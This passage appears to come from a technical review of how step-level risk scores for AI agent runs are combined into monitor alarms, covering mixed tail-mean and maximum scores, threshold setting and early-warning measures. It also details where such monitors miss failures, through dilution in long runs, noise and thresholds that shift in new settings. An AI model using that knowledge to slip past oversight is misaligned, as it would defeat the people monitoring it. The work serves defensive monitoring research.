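The filter also undermines the claim that the measured surprisal is an unbiased estimate. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the filter drops any token with a probability above 0.8. It keeps only the unlikely token, whose surprisal is 2.30, although the expected surprisal over both tokens is 0.33. The signal can still be useful for ranking runs, but the bias invalidates the published interpretation.

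### The mixed score as weights on sorted steps

The mixed score is

(1 − w) × tail mean + w × r_(1)

The highest step risk appears in both parts, so the formula assigns these weights to the sorted steps:

highest step: w + (1 − w)/K

each other step in the tail: (1 − w)/K

each step below the tail: 0

With k = 0.1 and w = 0.3, the 40-step running example has K = 4. The highest step has a weight of 0.475 and each of the other three has 0.175. At 400 steps, K is 40 and the weights are 0.3175 and 0.0175. The scores are

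40 steps: 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.62

400 steps: 0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.368

If the m critical steps fit in the tail, the general formula without noise is

b + w(s − b) + (1 − w)m(s − b)/K

The last term shrinks as the run gets longer, but the middle one doesn't. The failing run's score therefore falls towards 0.34 but never below it, while a harmless run scores 0.10. This is the main practical difference from the tail mean, which falls towards the background level.

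For a fixed w, the mixed score behaves more like the maximum as runs get longer. The highest step counts 2.7 times as much as any other tail step in a run of 40 steps, 18 times as much at 400 steps and 172 times as much at 4,000.

With k = 0.1, w has no effect at all in runs shorter than 20 steps, because the tail mean then equals the maximum.

### Coherence

Artzner and colleagues introduced the term "coherent" for risk measures with four desirable properties. The table restates these properties in terms of step risks, for runs of the same length.

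| Property | Meaning for a trajectory score |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising a step risk never lowers the score |
| Translation invariance | Adding 0.1 to every step risk adds 0.1 to the score |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every step risk doubles the score |
| Subadditivity | If every step risk is the sum of two parts, the score is at most the sum of the scores of those parts |

In finance, subadditivity means that the risk of a combined portfolio is never more than the sum of the separate portfolios' risks. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) gives an example in which the tail averages of two holdings add up to 1,600, while the tail average of the two combined is 1,000.

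The mixed score has all four properties. The first three follow from its weights, which are non-negative and sum to 1. For subadditivity, each step's risk is the sum of two parts. In the K steps with the highest combined risk, the first parts can't add up to more than the K highest first parts in the run, and the same is true of the second parts. Dividing by K proves subadditivity for the tail mean. The maximum is the case K = 1, and a weighted sum with non-negative weights preserves the inequality.

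The published proof of coherence has an error that does not affect TRACER. The proof treats the maximum as a norm, meaning the largest absolute value, and is stated for all real numbers. But raising the scores (−3, 0) to (0, 0) lowers their largest absolute value from 3 to 0, which violates monotonicity. TRACER's step risks are never negative, so their largest absolute value is the same as their maximum. A monitor with signed scores would have to use the ordinary maximum.

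Coherence rules out some plausible formulas, such as the mean plus two standard deviations. Under that formula, a four-step run with risks of 0, 0, 0 and 1 scores 0.25 + 2 × 0.43 = 1.12, while a run with a risk of 1 at every step scores 1.00. The second run ranks lower even though it is at least as risky at every step.

However, the plain mean and the maximum are also coherent, although Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, calls the mean "perhaps too 'feeble'" and the worst case "very conservative". He also notes that any weighted average of coherent measures is coherent, so the mixed score is coherent for every w from 0 to 1, including 0 and 1 themselves, where only one of its two parts remains.

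Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, worked out exactly which weights on sorted values are coherent. They must be non-negative, sum to 1 and never give a worse value less weight than a better one. For a 40-step run, all of these sets of weights qualify:

mean: 0.025 on every step

tail mean: 0.25 on each of the top four

maximum: 1 on the top step

mixed score: 0.475 on the top step and 0.175 on each of the next three

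Acerbi found no purely financial reason to prefer one set of weights to another. The choice depends on the investor's attitude to risk and on the distribution of losses. For a monitor, the choice of weights depends on what failures look like and how noisy the step scores are.

The axioms also don't determine how a score should change as runs get longer, because they apply only to comparisons between runs of equal length. For example, a score can be coherent at each length and still halve whenever harmless steps double the length of a run.

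A monitor may need a score that rises when risk is repeated, and coherence rules this out. Positive homogeneity and translation invariance together force a run with the same risk c at every step to score exactly c, however long the run is. Noisy-or does rise with repeated risk, but it isn't coherent because it violates positive homogeneity. Two steps at 0.1 score 0.19, while two steps at 0.2 score 0.36 rather than 0.38. Both noisy-or scores are the correct probability of harm if the chances of harm at each step are independent.

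Tayebati and colleagues also use subadditivity to divide a run's risk between the agent and the user. They set the user's steps to zero to score the agent, and vice versa. The sum of the two scores is never lower than the score of the whole run, but it can be much higher. Suppose the agent and user take alternate steps in the 40-step example and each makes one critical mistake. With k = 0.1 and w = 0.3, each scores 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.48. The sum is 0.96, compared with 0.62 for the run, because each party has its own tail and maximum. This contradicts the paper's claim that the split avoids double counting, though the split can still show which party's steps look worse.

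### Stability

The stability theorem establishes the 1-Lipschitz property mentioned earlier, which follows from two of the coherence axioms. If no step risk changes by more than e, each new risk is at most the old one plus e, so by monotonicity and translation invariance the new score is at most the old score plus e. Swapping the old and new risks gives the bound in the other direction.

*The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022) states the result for every measure with these two properties. The K-th highest step risk alone has both, even though it isn't coherent, so stability in this sense gives no additional reason to choose the mixture.

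The limit applies to TRACER's signals after weighting. If β is 3 and the error in the tool gap is 0.1, the step risk can be wrong by 0.3. Large weights can therefore magnify embedding errors before aggregation.

A stricter test is to change just one step. If the top step's risk rises by e, the mixed score rises by e times its weight, w + (1 − w)/K. With w = 0.3, this is always more than 0.3e, however long the run is. The earlier harmless 400-step run with one step wrongly scored 0.90 therefore gets almost the same score as the failing run:

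harmless run with one wrong score: 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.354

failing run with two critical steps: 0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.368

The two runs' weighted sums differ by 0.014, less than the 0.02 between their tail means. Adding the maximum raises both scores by nearly the same amount, so it can't help distinguish one false spike from two real ones.

### The bound on failure probability

The most ambitious theorem uses the mixed score to limit the probability that a run breaks down. It assumes that a run can break down only if a failure condition, such as a loop, arises at one or more steps. Let λ_t be the probability that this happens at step t, given everything before it. As with noisy-or, the sum of the separate chances is an upper limit, called the union bound:

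P(breakdown) ≤ E[λ_1 + … + λ_N]

Here E denotes the average over possible runs of the same length. The first assumption, "risk dominates hazard", is that some constant c makes λ_t ≤ c × r_t at every step. It follows that

P(breakdown) ≤ c × E[r_1 + … + r_N]

The second assumption, "tail sparsity", is that the step risks outside the tail add up to no more than a number η. The risks inside the tail add up to K times the tail mean, so

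P(breakdown) ≤ c × K × E[tail mean] + c × η

Finally, Tayebati and colleagues replace the tail mean with their score. They observe that the mixed score is at least (1 − w) times the tail mean, and obtain

P(breakdown) ≤ [cK/(1 − w)] × E[mixed score] + c × η

The factor 1/(1 − w) is unnecessary. The maximum is never below the tail mean, so the mixed score, a weighted average of the two, is never below it either and can replace it directly. With w = 0.3, the published version makes the first term 43% larger than it needs to be. The factor grows without limit as w approaches 1, but the corrected bound holds even at w = 1.

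Correcting the bound makes another problem easier to see, which is that the theorem supports leaving the maximum out of the combined score. For the same run, the mixed score rises with w unless the tail mean already equals the maximum, so the bound is tightest at w = 0, where the maximum has no weight.

It favours the plain mean even more. The sum of all step risks is N times the mean, so the line before tail sparsity is already a bound:

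P(breakdown) ≤ c × N × E[mean]

Using tail sparsity can only loosen this bound, because it replaces the actual risk outside the tail with an upper limit. The plain mean therefore gives a bound that is at least as tight and needs fewer assumptions.

If the risk outside the tail is exactly zero, the tail mean is N/K times the plain mean, so both rank runs of the same length identically. The tail mean's practical advantage comes from ignoring noise in ordinary steps, but under the tail sparsity assumption, nearly all of that noise is absent.

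The table shows how weak these bounds are. It uses the failing run with c = 1, k = 0.1 and w = 0.3, and treats that run's scores as averages over runs. It sets η to the smallest value that satisfies tail sparsity, which is 3.6 at 40 steps and 36 at 400.

| Version of the bound | 40 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 5.6 | 41.6 |
| Tail mean | 5.6 | 41.6 |
| Mixed score, without the extra factor | 6.1 | 50.7 |
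| Mixed score, as published | 7.1 | 57.0 |

All eight values exceed 1, so they are uninformative as bounds on a probability. Harmless runs have the same problem, since their background risk alone adds up to 4 over 40 steps and 40 over 400 steps. A smaller c doesn't help much. If a critical step scored 0.90 has a 50% chance of causing a breakdown, c must be at least 0.56, and a background risk of 0.10 per step then brings the bound to 1 after 18 steps.

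TRACER's token filter makes this kind of background risk hard to avoid. If it drops tokens with a probability above 0.9, every remaining token has a surprisal of at least 0.105. Any step with at least one remaining token therefore has a step risk of at least 0.105, so the total grows with the number of such steps. Tail sparsity with a small, fixed η can't hold in long runs made up mostly of these steps.

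The first assumption is also hard to satisfy. The hazard λ_t depends only on what happened before the step, while the monitor computes r_t after it. If a step had a 20% chance of going wrong but scored 0.02, c would have to be at least 10. The proof needs only a weaker condition, that the hazard is at most c times the score expected before the step. But even this condition fails if an agent can make a kind of mistake that all four signals miss.

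The theorem also uses the average score to bound the average probability of breakdown across runs. It doesn't show that a run with a higher score is more likely to fail, which a monitor relies on when it ranks runs by score.

Opoku and Banahene get a more useful guarantee, without assuming tail sparsity, by setting their threshold on past runs. They assume only that the past runs and the next run are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. With 199 past runs and a 5% target, they would choose the highest threshold at which the monitor would have accepted no more than nine failed runs. The probability that the next run fails and the monitor accepts it is then at most 5%, apart from a small error from trying only a limited set of thresholds. The same proof would work if the mean, the maximum or the mixture replaced noisy-or.

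### A hedge against an unknown pattern

The stronger case for the mixture comes from statistical tests for signals of unknown sparsity. Tests based on the maximum suit signals with a few spikes and those based on a sum suit signals with many, so *Asymptotic Independence of the Quadratic form and Maximum of Independent Random Variables* (2022) recommends combining the two.

The following table applies this reasoning to the mixed score, extending the earlier comparison of 400-step runs. As before, each critical step is 2σ above the background, the noise is independent and normal, and the false-alarm rate is 2%. The mixed-score figures are approximate and use k = 0.1 and w = 0.3.

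| Critical steps | Maximum | Tail mean | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| 4 | 13% | 11% | 16% |
| 10 | 27% | 48% | 45% |
| 20 | 46% | 93% | 83% |
| 40 | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

The weighted sum matches the maximum for two critical steps, does slightly better than both of its parts for four, and stays fairly close to the tail mean for ten or more. It loses at most ten percentage points, while the maximum alone could lose 47. The tail mean alone would lose little here, so the weighted sum mainly protects against using the maximum on a pattern that doesn't suit it. The tail mean's weakness appears in longer runs.

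In the running example with σ = 0.1, the expected mixed scores are

| Steps | Harmless run | Failing run |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

At 4,000 steps, the two runs' tail means are almost equal, but their mixed scores are still 0.15 apart. The harmless run's mixed score also rises more slowly than the maximum, and its spread shrinks as it rises, so the same threshold of about 0.36 keeps false alarms near or below 2% at all three lengths.

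This result depends on normal noise. With the exponential noise described earlier, the threshold for 2% false alarms is about 0.54 at 400 steps. The failing run then scores about 0.53 on average, so the monitor usually misses it.

The mixture also works poorly when risk rises slightly across much of a run. If 100 of 400 steps are 0.5σ above the background, it catches about 15% of failing runs, compared with 38% for the tail mean and 67% for the plain average.

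### Combining evidence instead of raw scores

The statistical literature usually combines p-values rather than raw scores. The p-value of a maximum is the probability that a harmless run would have a maximum at least that high. Converting the tail mean and the maximum to p-values puts them on the same scale. If the calculation accounts for run length, the conversion also keeps the balance between them from shifting as runs get longer.

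One such method is the pair of alarms described earlier, each allowed half of the permitted false alarms. *Spatial-Sign based Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2024) shows that the pair detects at least as many failures as either test alone at that halved rate. For the ten critical steps in the table, alarms with a 1% false-alarm rate catch about 19% of failing runs with the maximum and 38% with the tail mean. Together they catch between 38% and 50%, depending on how often they catch the same runs, similar to the mixed score's 45%.

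Another method, the Cauchy combination, transforms the p-values so that a very small one dominates. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) uses it to combine a maximum with a sum. With equal weights, two p-values of 0.03 combine to 0.03, while p-values of 0.001 and 0.5 combine to about 0.002. One very small p-value is therefore enough to make the combined p-value small, even if the other measure looks normal.

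These combinations benefit from measures that provide different information. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that sums and maxima become independent as the number of variables grows, under conditions that allow some dependence between the variables. The paper's combined tests performed well in simulations with both sparse and widespread signals. TRACER's two parts are less distinct because the tail mean includes the maximum. In a 40-step run with K = 4, the highest-scoring step has a quarter of the weight in the tail mean.

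With raw scores, w can also differ from the maximum's actual share of influence on the mixed score. At 400 steps and w = 0.3, the maximum contributes noise of about 0.11σ to the mixed score and the tail mean about 0.07σ, although the tail mean has 70% of the weight. At 4,000 steps, the contributions are about 0.10σ and 0.02σ, so differences between harmless runs come almost entirely from the maximum.

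### The wider family of weighted tails

Acerbi calls a coherent weighted average of sorted values a spectral risk measure. TRACER's mixture is one of the simplest, with one weight for the top step and another for the rest of the tail. Pan and colleagues also use a spectral tail measure, which they apply to the possible outcomes of an action. They normalise its weights so that the result stays in the same units as their risk budget.

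Every spectral measure is also a weighted average of tail means of different sizes, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains for the continuous case. In a four-step run, for example, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the sorted steps are equivalent to

0.1 × maximum + 0.2 × mean of the top two + 0.3 × mean of the top three + 0.4 × plain mean

A designer worried about slightly raised risk throughout a run could therefore add the plain mean to TRACER's mixture and still have a coherent score. But giving all three parts equal weight would barely help detect that risk. When 100 of 400 steps rise by 0.5σ, the mean rises by 0.125σ, which adds only 0.04σ to the combined score. The maximum adds about 0.13σ of noise, which hides the increase. Dividing each part by its usual spread in harmless runs of the same length would fix the imbalance, but that requires enough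 harmless runs at each length to estimate the spreads.

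## Fitting k and w, and setting the alarm threshold

To use the mixed score, a designer must choose the tail fraction k, the weight w on the maximum, and a threshold for the alarm. The first two affect how the monitor ranks runs, and the threshold determines how many it flags. Failed and successful runs both help fit k and w. The threshold depends mainly on the highest scores among harmless runs, so setting it well takes many more harmless runs than fitting k and w does.

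### Fitting on labelled runs

Tayebati and colleagues fit five parameters together: the three signal weights α, β and γ, the fraction k and the weight w. They compare the score s_i of every failed run with the score s_j of every successful run, and look for the parameters with the lowest average of

log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)/τ))

Here τ sets how large a gap between the two scores counts as clear. The term is close to zero if the failed run scores far above the successful one, 0.69 if they tie, and larger still the further the failed run scores below the successful one. The average over pairs is a smooth substitute for the share of wrongly ordered pairs, so lowering it tends to raise AUROC.

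The search starts with a coarse grid of values for the signal weights and k, then uses a finer grid around the best ones, and sets w last. The step signals don't change during the search, so testing each new setting takes little computation. Tayebati and colleagues note that the tuned settings give more weight to the tool gap and less to weaker signals.

As an example, take two failed and two successful runs of 20 steps each, with the signal weights already fixed. With k = 0.2, each run's tail contains four steps.

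| Run | Four highest step risks | Tail mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, failed | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.9 |
| B, failed | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.6 |
| C, successful | 0.7, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.7 |
| D, successful | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.4 |

The tail mean wrongly ranks A below D, and the maximum wrongly ranks B below C. A coarse search over w with τ = 0.1 gives

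| w | AUROC | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.372 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.231 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.204 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.264 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.393 |

A finer search around w = 0.5 finds the lowest loss, 0.202, at about w = 0.45. This doesn't improve the ordering, since every w between 0.05 and 0.73 orders all four pairs correctly. The fitted w also depends heavily on which runs failed. The loss would be lowest at w = 1 if A were the only failed run, and at w = 0 if B were.

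### What the fit can't settle

τ²-bench has 50 airline tasks, 115 shop tasks and 114 telecoms tasks, and only some of the runs are available for tuning because the rest are needed for testing. Tayebati and colleagues don't report how they split the runs, which values they searched or which k and w they chose. If a grid had five values for each of the signal weights and k, its first stage alone would try 625 combinations.

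An AUROC of 0.70 measured on 25 failed and 25 successful runs has a standard error of about 0.07. If ten settings all had a true AUROC of 0.70 and their errors were independent, the highest measured AUROC would average about 0.81. Settings tested on the same runs make similar errors, so the actual inflation is smaller, but the best setting's score is still too high on average. Separate test runs give an unbiased score for the chosen setting, but they can't show that it was the best choice.

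It may be impossible to separate the effects of k and w using only short runs. In the example above, k = 0.1 with w = 0.25 gives all four runs the same scores as k = 0.2 with w = 0.5. Both settings also give the 40-step running example a score of 0.60. But at 400 steps, the failing run scores 0.33 under one setting and 0.51 under the other. In runs of fewer than 20 steps, w has no effect if k is 0.1 or less. A designer with only short runs would do better to fix k in advance, based on the number of critical steps expected in deployment, and compare a few widely spaced values of w.

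The loss also has the wrong target for most monitors, because it counts all pairs of runs equally. Compare two settings:

- Under setting X, failed runs score one standard deviation above successful ones on average, and both groups are normally distributed. AUROC is 0.76.
- Under setting Y, half of the failed runs score above every successful run, and the other half look just like successful runs. AUROC is 0.75.

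Selecting for the highest AUROC would favor X, but at a 2% false-alarm rate X catches 15% of failures and Y catches 51%. X resembles a score that detects slightly raised risk throughout a run, and Y one that detects only large spikes.

One remedy is to compare the failed runs only with the highest-scoring tenth of the successful runs, since those cause the false alarms. Another is to choose the k and w that catch the most failures at the false-alarm rate the monitor will use. Both need plenty of successful runs, because with only 25, a single false alarm makes the rate 4%.

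### Checking the fit

Nested validation tests the whole fitting procedure. With 50 tasks, the designer could hold out ten, choose k, w and the threshold by cross-validation on the other 40, and test the result on the ten. Repeating this five times with a different ten held out each time tests every task once, using settings chosen without it. This can change the conclusion, as it did for the computer-use monitor CURA, which lost its advantage over a simple token count when its developers repeated the signal selection inside each fold.

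All runs of the same task belong in the same fold. Otherwise the fit can exploit the difficulty of a task that appears in both training and test data, which inflates the test results. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* follows this rule and also standardises its features using averages and spreads computed from the training folds alone. In a stricter test, it held out whole categories of website and trained on the same amount of data from the other categories. AUROC fell by only 0.0005 on average.

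The paper is less strict about thresholds. For each limit on the false alarm rate, it reports the highest detection rate that any threshold achieves on the runs being evaluated. With a 5% limit, its combined monitor caught 19.9% of failures, and with a 20% limit it caught 41.2%. These figures are optimistic because a real monitor must set its threshold before it sees the runs. The bias is probably small with the 1,576 runs used here, but it could be large with 50.

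The length-only baseline described earlier, the plain tail mean and the plain maximum should all be tested on the same folds as the mixed score. If neither the tail mean nor the maximum does clearly worse than the mixed score, w isn't worth fitting. Separate results for short, medium and long runs show whether the chosen k and w work only at the most common run length.

### Thresholds that depend on length

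The most direct correction for length is to set the threshold on harmless runs of similar length. Suppose a length band contains n harmless runs and the designer wants a false-alarm rate of at most α. The threshold is the score in position

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

when the runs are sorted from lowest to highest. For α = 0.02 and n = 49, this is position 49, the highest score in the band. If the next harmless run comes from the same source, the probability that it scores above the threshold is at most 2%.

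That probability is an average over all the sets of 49 harmless runs the designer might have collected. For any one set, the threshold has a 14% chance of producing a true false-alarm rate above 4%. With 499 harmless runs, the chance is below 1%. Narrower length bands correct more precisely for length but contain fewer runs each, and very long runs are usually the scarcest.

The Šidák correction instead sets a threshold for single steps by reversing the earlier false-alarm formula for the maximum. If ordinary steps are independent, a false-alarm rate of α over N steps allows a per-step rate of

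1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

For 1% over 400 steps, this is

1 − 0.99^(1/400) = 0.0025%

or about one ordinary step in 40,000. A designer needs about 40,000 harmless steps to expect even one score above that threshold. To expect ten, which would still be a rough basis for an estimate, takes 400,000 steps, or 1,000 harmless runs of 400 steps.

The correction therefore needs about as much data as setting the threshold on whole runs. But it can pool steps from runs of different lengths, so a company with many short runs and few long ones could still estimate a threshold for the long ones. This works only if steps in long runs have similar scores to steps in short ones. If falsely high scores come in bursts, the threshold will be too high. With bursts of ten, for example, the false-alarm rate over 400 steps is nearer 0.1% than 1%, and the monitor misses failures it could have caught. The correction applies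 only to the maximum, so a tail mean or mixed score needs a threshold based on whole runs.

Matching the length isn't enough if the harmless runs differ in other ways. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on code-agent runs that language models had written from descriptions of 127 kinds of security incident. A judge model wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless runs in one set and 36.4% in another. A monitor based on 847 text patterns wrongly flagged 77.8% in the first set and 18.6% in the second. The second set came from the templates the researchers had used to develop the patterns, which explains the pattern monitor's better result there, but less obviously the judge's worse one.

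The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often runs go wrong. Felicia and colleagues calculate that if 8.1% of runs go wrong, 60% of the judge's alarms would be correct. If only one run in 1,000 went wrong, the figure would be 1.7%. The 60% is uncertain because it relies on a false-alarm rate estimated from six false alarms in 108 runs. A 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2.6% to 11.6%, so the share of correct alarms could be between 42% and 76%.

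### Limiting missed failures

The thresholds so far limit false alarms. Opoku and Banahene limit missed failures instead, using a method called conformal risk control. Their system, ToolChain-CRC, sets its acceptance threshold λ using n completed runs that people or automatic checks have labelled as failed or successful. It chooses the highest λ for which

(1 + number of failed runs it would accept) / (n + 1) ≤ α

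Suppose four of 19 past runs failed, with scores of 0.35, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For α = 0.10, the rule can accept one of these failures, since (1 + 1)/20 = 0.10, but not two, so λ must be just below 0.55. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the possibility that the next run fails.

This keeps the probability that the next run both fails and is accepted at or below α, apart from a small error, provided the past runs and the next one are exchangeable. A new model, a new tool or a different mix of tasks can break this assumption.

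Longer runs can break the guarantee too. Even if the mix of lengths stays the same, the guarantee holds only on average, so a low risk on short runs can offset a high risk on long ones. With noisy-or, the system's default score, the more likely problem is saturation, where scores on long runs approach 1 and the system would send nearly all of those runs for review. Separate thresholds for each length band would help, but every band would need enough labelled runs.

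The guarantee also doesn't directly limit the failure rate among accepted runs. Opoku and Banahene's most demanding test used an agent that looked up passages and sometimes called a counting tool. Halfway through, they made retrieval harder and added more tool tasks. The target α was 0.08. The table shows the results after the change. Risk is the share of all runs that failed and were accepted.

| Rule | Risk | Share of runs with an intervention |
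|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.355 | 56.4% |
| Full ToolChain-CRC | 0.055 | 86.4% |

ToolChain-CRC met its target, but it accepted only 13.6% of the runs, and

0.055 / 0.136 = 40%

of those had failed. This is less bad than it sounds, because retrieval failed in 91.4% of all runs after the change, so the system did find most of the few good ones. But a user who took "risk below 8%" to mean that 8% of accepted runs would fail would be badly mistaken. The target is easy to meet by accepting almost nothing, so the intervention rate has to appear beside the risk, as Opoku and Banahene themselves recommend.

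A version that scored whole trajectories but didn't adjust to the change had a risk of 0.229, almost three times the target. Risk can exceed the target by this much when the runs stop being exchangeable. The full method adjusts by giving more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones. It then reports how many past runs effectively support the threshold, an average of 321.

A second theorem covers this weighted version, but it requires a safety margin of

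√[ln(M/δ) / (2 × effective number of runs)]

where M is the number of thresholds tried and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. With 321 runs and δ = 0.05, trying even four thresholds makes the margin larger than the whole target of 0.08. No threshold can then satisfy the theorem's condition. The theorem also adds a term for the remaining difference between past and current runs, which someone has to estimate. The good result after the change is therefore an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't explain.

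The tests also can't show how the method would behave over hundreds of steps, because the agent goes through only about five stages per task.

### Scoring a run in progress

A monitor that can stop a run must score the run before it ends. As shown earlier, the tail mean can fall as the run continues, but the maximum cannot. The table shows a run with a single spike of 0.90 in the first ten steps and a risk of 0.10 at every other step, with k = 0.1 and w = 0.3.

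| Steps so far | Maximum | Tail mean | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the mixed score would raise the alarm at step 10 and withdraw it by step 40, although nothing has made the spike less serious. A monitor that pauses the run at the first alarm avoids this reversal, but its decision then depends on the highest value the running score reaches, so its threshold has to be based on that value.

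Checking at every step can greatly raise the false-alarm rate of a fractional tail mean, but it doesn't change the maximum's. For the running example's harmless run with normal noise of σ = 0.1, a threshold of about 0.295 gives a 2% false-alarm rate if the monitor checks only at step 400. If it checks at every step with the same threshold, the rate passes 38% by step 19, because up to that point the tail mean is the highest score so far.

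The designer can correct this by giving each step its own threshold, based on the scores of harmless runs at the same point. A fixed-count tail mean also helps, since it can't fall once the run has K steps, though its threshold still has to allow for run length. The simplest method is to record the highest running score in each harmless run and set one threshold from those peaks.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, use the last method. DreamGuard is a small recurrent neural network that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It estimates how likely the action is to cause harm immediately and how likely the run so far is to be heading for harm. It smooths the second estimate, p_t, in two ways. One is a decaying average:

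new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × p_t

The other average is the plain mean of the most recent estimates. The researchers tried values of β from 0.35 to 0.80 and windows of two to four steps. A noisy-or formula combines both averages with the immediate estimate, and the monitor intervenes if the result reaches a threshold. A separate threshold blocks actions whose immediate estimate is very high.

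A decaying average has a memory of fixed length, so a long history can't dilute the effect of new scores. With β = 0.80 and a background of 0.10, a single spike of 0.90 raises the average to 0.26, and ten more ordinary steps bring it down to 0.12. The average also reduces the standard deviation of independent noise from σ to σ/3. With σ = 0.1, the spike is 4.8 standard deviations above the background, compared with 8 in the raw scores. Ten consecutive steps at 0.30 bring the average to 5.4 standard deviations above the background, compared with 2 in the raw scores. Decaying averages therefore suit runs of consecutive bad steps, as the rolling means discussed earlier do. If two critical steps are far apart, the first has almost no effect on the average by the time the second occurs.

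The start of a run needs care. DreamGuard's decaying average begins at zero, so it responds slowly at first. With β = 0.80, a first step at 0.90 raises it only to 0.18. The recent window contains only that value, so its mean is 0.90, with no smoothing.

When Lin, Yu and colleagues removed both averages, the share of unsafe runs caught on a set of security tasks fell from 77.2% to 70.1%, and false alarms rose from 9.8% to 10.9%. A monitor that stops at the first alarm in effect uses a maximum, so this is some evidence that the maximum of a smoothed score can work better than the maximum of a raw one. They didn't test a running tail mean.

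Their threshold rule is the one given above for length bands, applied to the peaks of safe runs, except that it uses the highest peak available when there are too few runs to reach the required position. With 20 safe runs and a 2% target, the expected false-alarm rate would be 1/21, or 4.8%, and the designer would get no warning that the target had been missed.

The thresholds worked well on new runs from the benchmark they came from, with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. That is probably a single false alarm, since the percentages reported for that benchmark are consistent with 27 safe test runs. On three other benchmarks, the same thresholds gave false-alarm rates of 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4%. The web-agent monitor's AUROC hardly changed on new kinds of website, but AUROC depends only on how the runs are ranked. If a new setting raises every score, the ranking can stay the same while more safe runs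 cross the threshold. A company that deploys a monitor somewhere new should therefore collect harmless runs there and set the threshold again, even if it keeps the same k and w.

Training on unfinished runs requires labelling them, but the early steps of a run that eventually fails may have been fine. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* compared two ways of labelling. When every part of a failed run counted as failing, monitors with a threshold of 0.5 stopped between 87.3% and 93.0% of successful runs. When only the part from the key step onwards counted, they stopped between 27.6% and 28.6%. Part of this gap comes from using the same threshold for both. The first method labels more of the data as failing, which raises all the predictions, so a higher threshold would remove some of the false alarms.

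### Measuring how early an alarm comes

An alarm can be correct and still come too late to help. Felicia and colleagues label the step at which each bad run first breaks the rules, and measure the timing of the first alarm against it in three ways:

- The early intervention rate is the share of detected bad runs in which the alarm comes at the violation or up to three steps later.
- The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the violation to the alarm. It is negative if alarms tend to come before the violation.
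- Tokens saved is the share of the text from the violation onwards that the alarm would have kept the agent from acting on.

Suppose a 20-step run first breaks the rules at step 10 and the alarm comes at step 12. The alarm counts as early, and the gap is 2. If all steps are equally long, it saves 9 of 11 steps, or 82% of the tokens.

On the 216 runs held out for testing, the judge model caught 95.4% of bad runs, with an early intervention rate of 0.89. The pattern monitor caught 86.1%, with an early intervention rate of 0.23 and an average gap of −5.0 steps. Most of its alarms came before anything had gone wrong. Multiplying the percentage caught by the early intervention rate gives the share of all bad runs caught in time, which is 85% for the judge and 20% for the pattern monitor.

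Lin, Yu and colleagues measure earliness in nearly the opposite way, as the share of unsafe runs in which the monitor intervenes before the first hazardous action. An alarm that earns no credit in StepShield can therefore count as a success. DreamGuard reached 96.3% on its own benchmark, intervening 3.6 steps ahead on average. This measure is useful because harm can build up through steps that look innocent, but it also gives high scores to monitors that raise the alarm at everything. On the security tasks, a version of DreamGuard without its first stage of training intervened early in 63.0% of unsafe runs but gave false alarms on 92.0% of safe ones. The full system intervened early in 34.8% of unsafe runs. Any measure of earliness therefore needs a false-alarm rate beside it. Tayebati and colleagues give none for the threshold in their early-warning test.

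Run length also affects these measures. In a larger set of runs, the judge's early intervention rate was 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps, 0.59 for 9 to 14 and 0.47 for 15 to 20. A four-step window covers most of a short run and little of a long one, so random timing also does better on short runs. If run lengths and violation steps were chosen as the paper describes, an alarm at a random step would score about 0.56, 0.33 and 0.22 in the same bands. Felicia and colleagues conclude that longer runs are harder, but the judge's lead over random timing was smallest on the shortest runs. The same calculation gives about 0.37 for random timing over all lengths, well above the 0.24 that the paper reports for its held-out runs.

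None of these runs has more than 20 steps, and the monitors in the comparison raise the alarm at the first step they classify as unsafe. StepShield's labels would also let researchers compare when a running maximum, tail mean and mixed score raise the alarm, but with k = 0.1 the three scores would be identical until step 20.

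## What comparisons on real agents have found

Few studies have applied different aggregation rules to the same agent runs, and none of those discussed here compares a mixed score with both of its parts. Their results suggest that what each step's score measures is at least as important as the rule that combines the scores.

### TRACER on customer-service tasks

Tayebati and colleagues tested TRACER with three models on the airline, shop and telecoms tasks of τ²-bench. They compared it with four other measures of uncertainty:

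- Normalised entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.
- Self-reported confidence is the model's own rating.
- Semantic entropy usually involves sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how evenly they fall into the groups.
- SAUP weights each step's uncertainty by the situation the agent is in.

The table gives the AUROC for predicting which runs fail.

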